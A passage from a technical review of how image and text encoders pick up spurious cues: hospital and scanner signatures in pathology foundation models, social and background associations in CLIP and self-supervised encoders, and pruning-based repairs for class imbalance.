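Similar traces can have more serious consequences in medicine. To diagnose cancer, laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, then stain and scan them. Software divides each scan into small images called tiles. Developers have trained large encoders, known as pathology foundation models, on millions or billions of these tiles.

Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, so tiles from different hospitals look different, and people can sometimes see this when they compare tiles side by side. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows tiles from two Dutch hospitals, and those from one hospital are markedly more purple. The colour does not indicate whether the tissue is cancerous, so it is a spurious cue for diagnosis.

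The signature becomes dangerous when hospitals contribute different kinds of cases. If one hospital supplies mostly cancerous tissue and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier can get most answers right by recognising the hospital. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a case from a June 2026 study in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had learned to associate the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

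Phikon-v2, a pathology encoder released in 2024, is an extreme example of grouping by hospital. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, clustered its representations of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals and compared the clusters with the known labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The index was 0.46 for the hospital and 0.00 for whether the tile contained cancer.

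Their results also suggest that the hospital signature may come largely from the scanner, at least in this dataset. Three of the five hospitals used the same scanner model, and their tiles formed a single group. Tiles from the other two hospitals, which each used a different scanner, formed separate groups.

### The robustness index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a measure called the robustness index in January 2025. For every tile, it looks at the k nearest neighbours and counts how many share the tile's biological class and how many share its hospital. The index is the ratio of the two totals:

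$$R_k=\frac{\text{neighbours of the same class}}{\text{neighbours from the same hospital}}$$

PathoROB, a public benchmark that followed, uses a different formula with the same name. It ignores neighbours that share both properties or neither, because they do not reveal which property brought them close. Write SO for the number of neighbours with the same class and another hospital, and OS for the number with another class and the same hospital. The index is then

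$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

For example, take a tumour tile from hospital A and its ten nearest neighbours under two encoders.

| Neighbours | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 5 | 5 |
| Tumour, hospital B (SO) | 1 | 3 |
| Normal, hospital A (OS) | 3 | 1 |
| Normal, hospital B | 1 | 1 |
| Index from January 2025 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| PathoROB index | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

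A nearest-neighbour classifier would correctly answer "tumour" with either encoder, by six votes to four or eight to two. The index shows that the first encoder's neighbourhood depends more on the hospital. The older index can exceed 1, while PathoROB's runs from 0 to 1, so their scores are not comparable. The dividing line is 1 on the older index and 0.5 on PathoROB's, and both values mean that SO and OS are equal.

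### January 2025: one encoder above 1

De Jong and his co-authors tested ten pathology encoders on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five sources. They calculated the index from each tile's 50 nearest neighbours. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

Even 1.2 is a modest score, because an encoder that grouped tiles perfectly by cancer type and ignored the source would score about 4. An encoder that represented neither cancer type nor source would score about 1, since two random tiles in this dataset share a cancer type about as often as they share a source (21% of the time).

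The researchers also checked which sources misled a nearest-neighbour classifier, by tracing the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class for each misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong neighbours came from the same source as the misclassified tile. An encoder that ignored the source would score about 20%, because the analysis was restricted to two cancers with tiles from all five sources. The source was therefore closely involved in the errors, as well as easy to predict from the representations.

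One of the ten encoders was trained with a contrastive method, MoCo v3. A linear probe identified the source from its representations with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for Phikon-v2. But accuracy for the cancer was also lower, at 48.6% compared with 83.0%. The MoCo representations may contain less information about the source because they are worse overall.

### The current standing on PathoROB

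PathoROB contains about 100,000 tiles from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, which helped to develop it, the June 2026 study found weaknesses in all 20 encoders it tested, and classifiers could identify the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that those encoders' robustness indices ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

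In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported an average index of 0.886 for GenBio-PathFM, the highest among the ten encoders they tested before fine-tuning. Virchow2 was second with 0.858, and Phikon-v2 was last with 0.469. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), published in November, obtained almost the same scores for Virchow2 (0.861) and Phikon-v2 (0.470). These scores ranked third and 21st among the 23 encoders with published results.

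*Atlas 2* (2026) also reports state-of-the-art robustness for its family of pathology encoders. The company Aignostics was involved in both Atlas 2 and PathoROB, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

PathoROB averages the index over three datasets, which can hide a severe failure in one of them. Phikon-v2 scored 0.619 on tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and 0.768 on tissue from the oesophagus, but only 0.019 on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles from breast-cancer patients. The Camelyon score means that when a neighbour shared only a tile's class or only its hospital, it almost always shared the hospital.

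Yet a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 distinguishes tumour from normal tissue in Camelyon with about 95% accuracy. It can do this because the benchmark has plenty of labelled tiles of both classes from each hospital, so most of a tile's nearest neighbours share both its hospital and its class. It could do much worse if one hospital's labelled tiles were nearly all tumours, or if a tile came from a new hospital.

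### Measuring a margin for every tile

Grisi and colleagues found a flaw in PathoROB's index. A tile contributes to the score only if at least one of its k nearest neighbours is SO or OS. On Camelyon, with k = 11, only 10–46% of tiles met this condition, depending on the encoder. Two encoders can therefore be scored on largely different sets of tiles.

Their alternative, which they call the cross-confounder robustness margin, searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each type. It then compares their average cosine distances from the tile:

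$$\text{margin}=\frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}$$

The margin is positive if tiles of the same class from another hospital (SO) are closer, and negative if tiles of another class from the same hospital (OS) are closer. For example, average distances of 0.2 to the SO neighbours and 0.3 to the OS neighbours give a margin of 0.2, and swapping the distances gives −0.2.

In July 2026 they reported margins for 20 tile-level encoders. On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 encoders and negative for seven. It was highest for Virchow2 and CONCH, at 0.20, and lowest for Hibou-L, at −0.44. With Hibou-L, the typical tile's distance to tissue of the wrong class from the same hospital was only about 40% of its distance to tissue of the right class from the other hospital.

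An encoder can have a good median margin and still do badly on many tiles. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of tiles with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. On all three datasets, the tenth of tiles with the lowest margins had a negative average margin for every encoder.

Almost all the encoders represented the biology well. Nearest-neighbour accuracy at telling tumour from normal tissue ranged from 93% to 99%, and it only weakly predicted the margin. Accuracy at identifying the hospital predicted the margin much better, and encoders with higher accuracy tended to have lower margins (rank correlation −0.94).

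The encoders ranked similarly on the three datasets, but their scores differed. Only one encoder had a negative median on the TCGA tiles, and none did on the oesophagus tissue. Midnight-12k ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two datasets. Its training slides came only from TCGA, which may have helped it on the TCGA test, but other encoders trained on TCGA did not gain similarly.

### Does the margin predict errors?

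To test whether a low margin matters in practice, Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise tissue class as they strengthened the link between class and hospital in the training tiles. The link ranged from none to one where the hospital completely determined the class. They kept the number of training tiles and the share from each class and hospital constant. In the test tiles, class and hospital were independent.

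Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy as the link grew stronger. The rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on each of the other datasets. It was 0.64 to 0.85 on test tiles from new hospitals, where accuracy also depends on how well the probe generalizes to unfamiliar images. PathoROB's index predicted the losses about as well on familiar hospitals, so the margin's main advantage is that it identifies individual problem tiles.

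The problem also affects encoders that represent a whole slide at once. Grisi and colleagues tested four such encoders on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, and only PRISM had a positive median margin. When the link between class and centre grew stronger, the probe lost on average 7.8% of its above-chance accuracy with PRISM and 24.5% with Prov-GigaPath. It lost only 6.5% with MOOZY, whose median margin was slightly negative, so the margin does not perfectly predict the loss for a single encoder.

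### How far the training method explains the results

Few of these pathology encoders are strictly contrastive. The table lists the training method and median margin on Camelyon for all 20 tile-level encoders, and the average PathoROB index where Filiot and colleagues or the November 2026 study measured it.

| Encoder | Training method | Training slides | Median margin | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
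| Virchow2 | DINOv2 | 3.1 million | 0.20 | 0.858 |
| CONCH | Image–text | 21,400 | 0.20 | – |
| GenBio-PathFM | DINO and JEPA | 177,000 | 0.19 | 0.886 |
| CONCHv1.5 | Image–text, starting from UNI | 100,000 | 0.19 | – |
| H0-mini | Distillation from H-optimus-0 | 6,093 | 0.17 | 0.814 |
| Virchow | DINOv2 | 1.5 million | 0.16 | 0.815 |
| Midnight-12k | DINOv2 variant | 12,000 | 0.11 | 0.759 |
| H-optimus-1 | Undisclosed | Over 1 million | 0.08 | – |
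| H-optimus-0 | DINOv2 | 500,000 | 0.05 | 0.811 |
| UNI2-h | DINOv2 | Over 350,000 | 0.04 | 0.757 |
| MUSK | Image–text | 33,000 | 0.04 | – |
| mSTAR | Distillation from UNI | 11,765 | 0.02 | – |
| Prov-GigaPath | DINOv2 | 171,000 | 0.01 | 0.622 |
| UNI | DINOv2 | 100,000 | −0.03 | – |
| Hibou-B | DINOv2 | Over 1 million | −0.09 | – |
| GPFM | Distillation from several encoders | 72,280 | −0.10 | – |
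| Phikon | iBOT | 6,000 | −0.20 | 0.476 |
| Phikon-v2 | DINOv2 | 58,000 | −0.21 | 0.469 |
| Prost40M | DINO | 2,000 | −0.32 | – |
| Hibou-L | DINOv2 | Over 1 million | −0.44 | – |

Like DINO and DINOv2, iBOT trains a student to match a teacher without negative pairs, but the student also predicts the teacher's output for hidden parts of the image. JEPA similarly predicts the representations of hidden parts. In distillation, a new encoder learns to reproduce the output of existing ones. Only the three image–text encoders belong to a family that normally uses a contrastive loss.

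All seven encoders with negative medians used student–teacher training or distillation, so contrastive training does not explain the worst results. Student–teacher methods do not always produce poor results, though. Virchow2, which ties for the highest median, and Hibou-L, which has the lowest, were both trained with DINOv2.

The amount of training data explains some of the variation. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and training set size among the 20 encoders in the PathoROB study. Hibou-L is a clear exception, since it was trained on more than a million slides but had the lowest margin, while Midnight-12k did fairly well with 12,000.

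Grisi and colleagues also tested a DINOv2 encoder trained only on ordinary photographs. Its median margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was slightly worse at recognising tumours than any of them. Pathology training improved the representation of tissue, but in many encoders it seems to have strengthened the hospital signature more. This fits the spurious-cue theory, since both copies of a tile share the scanner's signature unless augmentation removes it.

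Image–text encoders do comparatively well here, although they were the most sensitive to cameras and compression in ordinary photographs. BIFOLD reports that they were among the best on PathoROB, and CONCH and CONCHv1.5 have two of the four highest margins. CONCHv1.5 started from UNI, which has a median of −0.03, and reached 0.19 after further training on 1.26 million image–caption pairs. The pairs added new images as well as captions, so either could explain the improvement.

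The reversal may occur because pathology captions describe the tissue and rarely mention the scanner, so the hospital signature does little to help match an image to its text. Captions alone do not guarantee robustness, since MUSK has a median of only 0.04. The choice of positive pairs may matter more than whether the loss is contrastive. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, an InfoNCE loss that paired images of the same tissue across scanners and stains raised the PathoROB index of all seven encoders tested.

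## Gender, race and background associations in naturally biased data

Cameras and scanners leave traces in an image regardless of what it shows. Internet data also contain associations in their subject matter. For example, most of the surgeons shown are men, and most of the polar bears stand on snow. Researchers can't adjust these associations the way they adjust a coloured background, so they usually audit an encoder after training.

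### Female attorneys and surgeons

Maity and colleagues studied about 400,000 English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, of which professor is the most common and rapper the least. Many occupations are mostly male or mostly female. For example, 85% of the surgeons' biographies describe men.

Maity et al. used the language model BERT as the encoder and trained it further with SimCSE, a version of SimCLR for text. SimCSE passes each text through the network twice, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, and treats the two outputs as a positive pair. They trained on three quarters of the biographies and measured distances on the rest.

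For an occupation with few women, the gender ratio is the distance from its women to the women in another occupation, divided by the distance from its women to its men. The ratio was 0.94 for attorneys and paralegals, so the encoder placed female attorneys closer, on average, to female paralegals than to male attorneys. It was 0.95 for surgeons and dentists. These two pairs stood out among several with ratios below 1.

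Both differences are small. If the distance between female and male attorneys were 0.50, the distance between female attorneys and female paralegals would be 0.47. But the two jobs differ in pay and seniority, so even a small shift could hurt female attorneys, for example if a recruiter searched for people similar to a male attorney.

The ratio does not explain why the women's biographies are close together. The researchers identified gender from the pronouns in each biography. If those pronouns were also in the encoder's input, women's biographies would resemble each other even if half of all attorneys were women. The closeness could also come from BERT's pretraining on a large amount of other text before the contrastive training began.

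### The association test

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) points out that most audits of vision–language models examine outputs such as captions and search results. Association tests examine the representations instead. They derive from psychology's Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant". Researchers adapted the test to word representations in 2017. Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan adapted it to images in 2021 and reported human-like biases in two unsupervised image models, one of them a later version of SimCLR.

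The image test uses four sets of pictures. X and Y show two groups, such as thin and overweight people, while A and B show two attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant things. For each picture w of a person, the test calculates how much more similar it is to A than to B, and then compares the two groups:

$$s(w)=\underset{a\in A}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \mathrm{sim}(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \mathrm{sim}(w,b),\qquad d=\frac{\underset{x\in X}{\mathrm{mean}}\ s(x)-\underset{y\in Y}{\mathrm{mean}}\ s(y)}{\underset{w\in X\cup Y}{\mathrm{std}}\ s(w)}$$

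The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s. For example, if s averages 0.05 for thin people and 0.02 for overweight people, and the standard deviation is 0.04, then d is 0.75. To see whether chance could produce such a difference, researchers shuffle the pictures between X and Y thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large.

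### An audit of 131 CLIP models

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) applied 26 such tests to 131 CLIP models, using images, text or both. The tests measured how strongly the models associated race, gender and age with pleasantness. As a baseline, they also compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

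Of the 3,406 results, 79% matched the direction of the associations documented in people. The baseline associations were the strongest, with average effect sizes above 1. Associations with social groups were weaker and varied more between models, and some were in the opposite direction. For instance, in the tests that used only images, the models tended to associate older people with pleasantness more strongly than they did younger people.

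The training dataset was the best predictor of effect size. The reference was CC12M, a set of 12 million image–text pairs whose creators replaced people's names with "person". Effect sizes were higher by 0.33 for models trained on LAION data, 0.35 for OpenAI's data, 0.36 for DataComp and 0.61 for DFN, in which a neural network selects the pairs. Architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect, although an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models had linked larger datasets to less bias.

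The regression pools all the tests, so the 0.61 for DFN does not measure racial or gender bias alone. Part of it may come from a stronger but harmless association between flowers and pleasantness. Developers filter data to make models more accurate, and more accurate models had stronger baseline associations (correlations of 0.44 to 0.82). For race, Ghate and colleagues found a significant correlation with accuracy only in the image-only tests (0.35). For gender, two correlations were negative, meaning that more accurate models associated men more strongly with pleasantness.

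Associations in the representations may carry over into systems built on them. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) links association-test results to bias in image and text search, but acknowledges that its evidence does not fully establish causation.

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (October 2026) audited SteerViT, which lets users direct an image encoder such as DINOv2 with a text prompt. In all seven released versions, prompts about crime directed the encoder towards Black people more than prompts about occupations did. For the most biased version, the difference was 0 with steering off and 0.092 at full strength. Prompts have no effect when steering is off, so the 0 is not evidence that DINOv2 itself lacks racial associations.

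In the race test, Qwen2.5-VL, a vision–language model, showed no clear difference between prompts about crime and prompts about occupations. In the gender test, however, it selected a woman 40.7 percentage points more often for occupations stereotyped as female than for those stereotyped as male, compared with 28.4 points for SteerViT. An encoder can therefore pass a test for one social bias and still have a strong bias of another kind.

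### Eleven self-supervised image encoders

CLIP learns from captions, which may themselves contain stereotypes. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, tested 11 encoders that learned from images alone. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so neither the architecture nor the dataset could explain differences between them. The researchers ran 39 association tests and counted a bias as present if its p-value was below a threshold.

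At a threshold of 0.01, each encoder classed as contrastive showed 8 to 12 biases. An encoder trained to predict how far an image had been rotated showed none, and ODC, which learns by grouping images into clusters, showed two. However, an encoder trained to predict the relative position of two image patches showed about as many biases as the contrastive ones.

Differences in ImageNet accuracy did not explain why some models were more biased than others. The patch-position encoder had one of the lowest accuracies (49.3%) but the greatest total bias strength. BYOL, with 71.6% accuracy, had more biases than a supervised network with 74.1%. ODC and the contrastive method NPID were almost equally accurate, at 57.7% and 56.6%, but NPID had many more biases.

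Later layers of a contrastive encoder tended to have both higher accuracy and more biases. Choosing a slightly earlier layer can sometimes reduce bias with little loss of accuracy. For NPID, the last two layers tested differed by 9% in total bias strength but by only 0.01% in accuracy.

Some of the detected biases do not come from learning, because a network with random weights also showed many of them. These included 13 social biases, which the researchers tested further by scrambling the pixels in the pictures of the two groups until no object was recognisable. Eleven of the 13 remained. The likely cause is brightness, since the pictures of pleasant things and the pictures of light skin both contain brighter pixels. The first layers of the trained encoders showed similar biases, probably for the same reason.

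### How strong is the evidence against contrastive training?

To test whether contrastive encoders have more biases than other encoders, Sirotkin and colleagues compared five contrastive encoders (NPID, SimCLR, MoCo, MoCo v2 and BYOL) with five others. They calculated the difference in the number of biases between the two groups, then regrouped the ten encoders and counted how often the difference became larger. They repeated this for thresholds from 0 to 0.1 and averaged the results, which gave a p-value of 0.045.

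Ten encoders can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so 0.045 means that about 11 of the groupings gave a larger difference. That is modest evidence, and the procedure overstates it by ignoring ties, which are common at strict thresholds because few encoders have any detected bias there. An average of p-values is also not itself a p-value, so a standard safeguard is to double it, which gives 0.09.

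The result also depends on counting BYOL as contrastive, although it trains without negative pairs. Moving it to the other group would probably weaken the result, because BYOL had many biases. If BYOL has as many biases as SimCLR, pushing negatives apart is unlikely to be the main cause of those biases. SwAV, a hybrid of clustering and contrastive learning, was in neither group.

The five encoders in the contrastive group also trained for longer, at 200 epochs each, while four of the other five trained for 70 to 105. Longer training could have strengthened associations regardless of the loss function. The results are therefore better evidence of a difference between these particular encoders than of a general effect of contrastive learning.

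### Why an audit cannot isolate the cause

An encoder might place pictures of women closer to pictures of kitchens than it places pictures of men. This could happen because the training photographs showed more women than men in kitchens, because the loss exaggerated a weak link, or because the test pictures of women and kitchens share the same lighting. An association test could give the same effect size in all three cases.

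A second encoder, trained in the same way on photographs in which gender and setting are independent, would help separate these causes. If the association disappeared, it would have come from the training data, whereas an association that remained would more likely come from the test pictures. Maity and colleagues had a comparable encoder for cars and trucks, but none of the three audits in the table had one.

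| Audit | Encoders | Training data | Training method | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maity and colleagues, biographies | 1 | One dataset | One method | One |
| Sirotkin and colleagues | 11 | Same for all | Varies | Same for all |
| Ghate and colleagues | 131 | Varies | CLIP for all | Varies |

The results of the two larger audits can't simply be combined. The finding that data matter more than architecture comes only from CLIP models, and the differences between training methods were found only on ImageNet. A dataset that produces strong associations in CLIP might produce weak ones in SimCLR, which is trained without captions.

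Auditing the training data as well as the model narrows down where the model's associations come from. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) audits a dataset used to train several CLIP models. But even a close match between the associations in the data and those in the model is not enough to determine how much the contrastive loss contributed.

### Objects entangled with their scenes

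Self-supervised encoders also learn which objects and backgrounds occur together. In *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021) attribute this partly to random cropping, because two crops of a safari photograph may show a giraffe and a zebra, or a zebra and grass. Purushwalkam and Gupta gave the same explanation for chairs and tables.

To measure the effect of background associations, researchers trained MoCo v2 and BYOL on photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, then trained a linear probe on the same photographs. The test images came from the Background Challenge, a benchmark of objects cut out and placed on other backgrounds.

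| Test images | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 89.2% | 87.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 60.3% | 58.0% |
| Background only, with the object covered by more background | 44.9% | 42.8% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because cutting and pasting affects both. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points for MoCo v2 and 21.3 for BYOL when the background no longer matched the class. Guessing would give 11%, so the background alone also contained a lot of information about the class. The similar results for the two methods again suggest that negative pairs are not the main cause.

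Part of the drop comes from the probe, which was trained on photographs whose backgrounds helped predict the class. Training a probe on images with random backgrounds would have shown how well the encoders represented the objects, but Mo and colleagues did not do this.

Larger encoders do much better on random backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports 81.1% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder and 91.9% for one with a large vision transformer. But CLIP was also trained on far more data, and with captions, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

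### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that existing benchmarks overstate CLIP's robustness because their designers chose cues that mislead ImageNet classifiers. The team built the CounterAnimal dataset to find cues that mislead CLIP.

They collected wildlife photographs of animals that are also ImageNet classes and labelled each photograph's background by hand. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified every photograph by choosing among 1,000 captions of the form "A photo of [class]", one for each ImageNet class. For each animal, they called the photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". They kept only animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between the two groups, which left 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs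 of 45 animals.

This CLIP model's accuracy for polar bears was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, it was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Average accuracy fell from 67.1% on easy photographs to 37.0% on hard ones. Some of this 30-point drop occurred because the researchers chose the easy and hard groups using this model's errors. The drop shrank to 23.5 points when they averaged over 80 differently worded captions.

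Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs, usually by 10 to 24 points. The drop tended to be smaller for larger models and for models trained on filtered data. With the same large encoder, it was 16.0 points for LAION-2B, 9.4 for DataComp and 10.2 for DFN. In the audit by Ghate and colleagues, however, models trained on DFN had the strongest human-like associations. Filtering that reduces dependence on backgrounds may leave social associations unchanged or even strengthen them.

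Top-5 accuracy fell much less than top-1 accuracy. For OpenAI's CLIP with the ViT-B/32 encoder, a small vision transformer, top-5 accuracy fell by 10.0 points and top-1 accuracy by 23.5. So in many of the additional errors, the right animal was still among the model's top five predictions.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether easy backgrounds were more common in CLIP's training data by examining the top search results for each animal in LAION-5B. They counted 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass, which fits their explanation. But for bramblings, a kind of finch, the "hard" background, sky, was more common than the "easy" one, grass, by 17 to 9.

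### How much of the drop comes from the background

A hard photograph may show a smaller animal or an awkward pose as well as an unusual background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tested the effect of the background by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. For a large CLIP model, this reduced the difference between easy and hard photographs from 15.0 points to 8.5, so the background was not the only cause.

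*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) traces individual errors to parts of the image. The method groups similar parts, hides one group at a time from the encoder's attention and measures how much the match with the predicted caption weakens. It classes an error as background-driven if the most influential parts lie mainly in the background.

They applied it to a CLIP model that misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors were background-driven. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was far more common. The method may miss cases in which the model relies mostly on the animal but the background determines which of two similar animals it predicts.

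Agarwal and colleagues then built a benchmark called COVAR, in which an image-editing model places objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. The same CLIP model's accuracy was an average of 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Unnatural edits could explain part of the loss, but the share of errors driven by the background also rose, to 15.6%.

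Models relied most on backgrounds when objects were small. Across 18 CLIP and SigLIP models, backgrounds caused 14–36% of errors at the original scale and 28–51% after the objects were shrunk. Even the most accurate model's accuracy on varied backgrounds fell from 65.2% to 39.3%.

### Is CLIP more robust than ImageNet classifiers?

In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP kept its accuracy better than ImageNet classifiers on sketches and other altered versions of ImageNet. On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found that CLIP lost more accuracy than ImageNet classifiers. But when they used an ImageNet classifier instead of CLIP to select the photographs, the ImageNet classifiers lost more. The table shows the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs for three sizes of vision transformer.

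| Encoder and training | Photographs chosen with CLIP | Photographs chosen with an ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CLIP (OpenAI data) | 23.5 points | 19.8 points |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet labels | 15.5 points | 22.9 points |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP (LAION-2B) | 20.0 points | 16.5 points |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 10.0 points | 18.4 points |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP (OpenAI data) | 15.1 points | 14.1 points |
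| ViT-L/16, ImageNet labels | 11.1 points | 19.6 points |

CLIP models and ImageNet classifiers each look less robust on photographs chosen using their own errors. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two kinds of model learn different spurious cues. They may also find different poses and species hard, which would produce the same reversal. Neither version of the test supports a general ranking of their robustness.

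CLIP's advantage on altered versions of ImageNet does not come mainly from having seen similar images in training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images until CLIP's data were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training set is. The largest drop in accuracy was on sketches, where it fell by 11% of its original value.

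The classifier on top of the encoder matters more. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared accuracy on images with strong and weak spurious cues, and found that CLIP lost much of its advantage when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet replaced the captions. The encoder was frozen, so the change came entirely from the classifier. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found that CLIP with captions was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and text inside images.

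Wang and colleagues also compared the losses directly by training on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched their class. In one typical setting with two classes, contrastive and supervised training both reached about 72% on digits with random colours. However, the contrastive training used perfect descriptions of digit and colour instead of captions, which made it ordinary classification of both properties. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about CLIP's loss on real captions.

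## What attempted repairs reveal about causes

Audits of finished encoders cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. Repairs are a better test because they change one part of training. For example, if rare classes do badly because they have too little weight in the loss, giving them more weight should help them more than it helps common classes. A repair that helps every class equally may still be useful, but it is weak evidence for the explanation that motivated it.

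### Giving rare examples more weight

Without labels, a training method has to find the rare images before it can give them more weight. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning*, did this with pruning, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero. Earlier research on supervised networks had found that pruning does the most damage to predictions for rare and unusual images. The method changes SimCLR in three steps:

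1. At the start of each epoch, make a pruned version of the encoder by zeroing its smallest weights (90% of them for CIFAR and 30% for ImageNet).
2. Augment each image twice, and pass one copy through the full encoder and the other through the pruned one.
3. Apply the usual contrastive loss to the two outputs and update the encoder.

An image's loss is about the same as in SimCLR if pruning barely changes its representation, but rises if pruning changes it a lot, because the two copies no longer match. In the car example from the first section, the anchor had a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and a loss of 0.65. If pruning lowers that similarity to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the loss rises to 1.11 and the pull between the two copies becomes 40% stronger.

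To check that pruning finds rare classes, Jiang and colleagues took the 1% of CIFAR-100 test images whose representations pruning changed most. Few of them came from common classes, especially late in training. The ordinary contrastive loss was a much poorer guide to rarity. When the researchers gave more weight to images with a high loss, accuracy fell from 47.3% to 46.5%. They suggest that random augmentation changes an image's loss too much for it to indicate rarity.

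On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, the pruning method raised linear-probe accuracy from 75.6% to 82.0%. SimCLR reached 80.9% on a balanced dataset of the same size, so the method more than made up for the imbalance. On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 55.5%, although SimCLR did no better with balanced data (46.7%). At least part of the gain must therefore come from something other than correcting the imbalance.

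The next table gives the change in accuracy for each third of the classes.

| Dataset and labels for the probe | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, all labels | +8.3 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, 1% of labels | +0.5 | +2.0 | +8.6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, all labels | +8.4 | +7.9 | +8.7 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 1% of labels | −1.0 | +3.5 | +4.6 |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, the rare classes in CIFAR-10-LT gained the least, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. With only 1% of the labels, the rare classes gained the most on both datasets and recovered roughly half of what they had lost to imbalance. The method therefore seems to improve the representations of all classes and also to favour rare classes, though the second effect is visible only when labels are scarce.

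### What the pruning theorem assumes

In 2026, Liao and colleagues used their sparse-coding model to analyse a similar method. The method removes whole neurons with small weights and uses the pruned network for both copies of an image, but it still updates the weights of the removed neurons. In their theory, neurons that specialise in a rare feature have small weights, so pruning removes them first. Images that contain the rare feature then have a higher loss and more influence on the next update.

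Theorem 3.2 of the paper gives the growth rate under pruning. Write α for the share of neurons removed, and ε for the frequency parameter of the rare feature. At each step, a specialised neuron's component along that feature grows by at least about the factor

$$1-\eta\lambda+c\,\eta\,\varepsilon^{2}\alpha\,\frac{\log\log d}{d}$$

where c is a constant and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. For every other feature, the corresponding growth term is at most of order α/d² instead of α/d. The difference arises because features are independent, so an image with the rare feature seldom contains any other particular feature.

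The theorem also guarantees that at least about m/d neurons specialise in the rare feature. In the earlier example, this is 10,000 neurons at any level of imbalance. Without pruning, the guarantee fell to 0.01 neurons when the most common feature was twice as frequent as the rarest.

These guarantees depend on the method removing so few neurons that every removed neuron specialises in the rare feature, and on the other features being about equally strong. Liao and colleagues argue informally that the process would continue with the next-weakest feature once the rare one has caught up, but leave out the detailed analysis. The theorem also cannot explain the results of Jiang and colleagues on CIFAR, because removing 90% of the weights must affect common features too.

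The experiments raised accuracy on every dataset. The gap is again between the most common and the rarest fifth of the classes.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Gap without pruning | Gap with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.93% | 91.52% | 1.54 | 1.28 |
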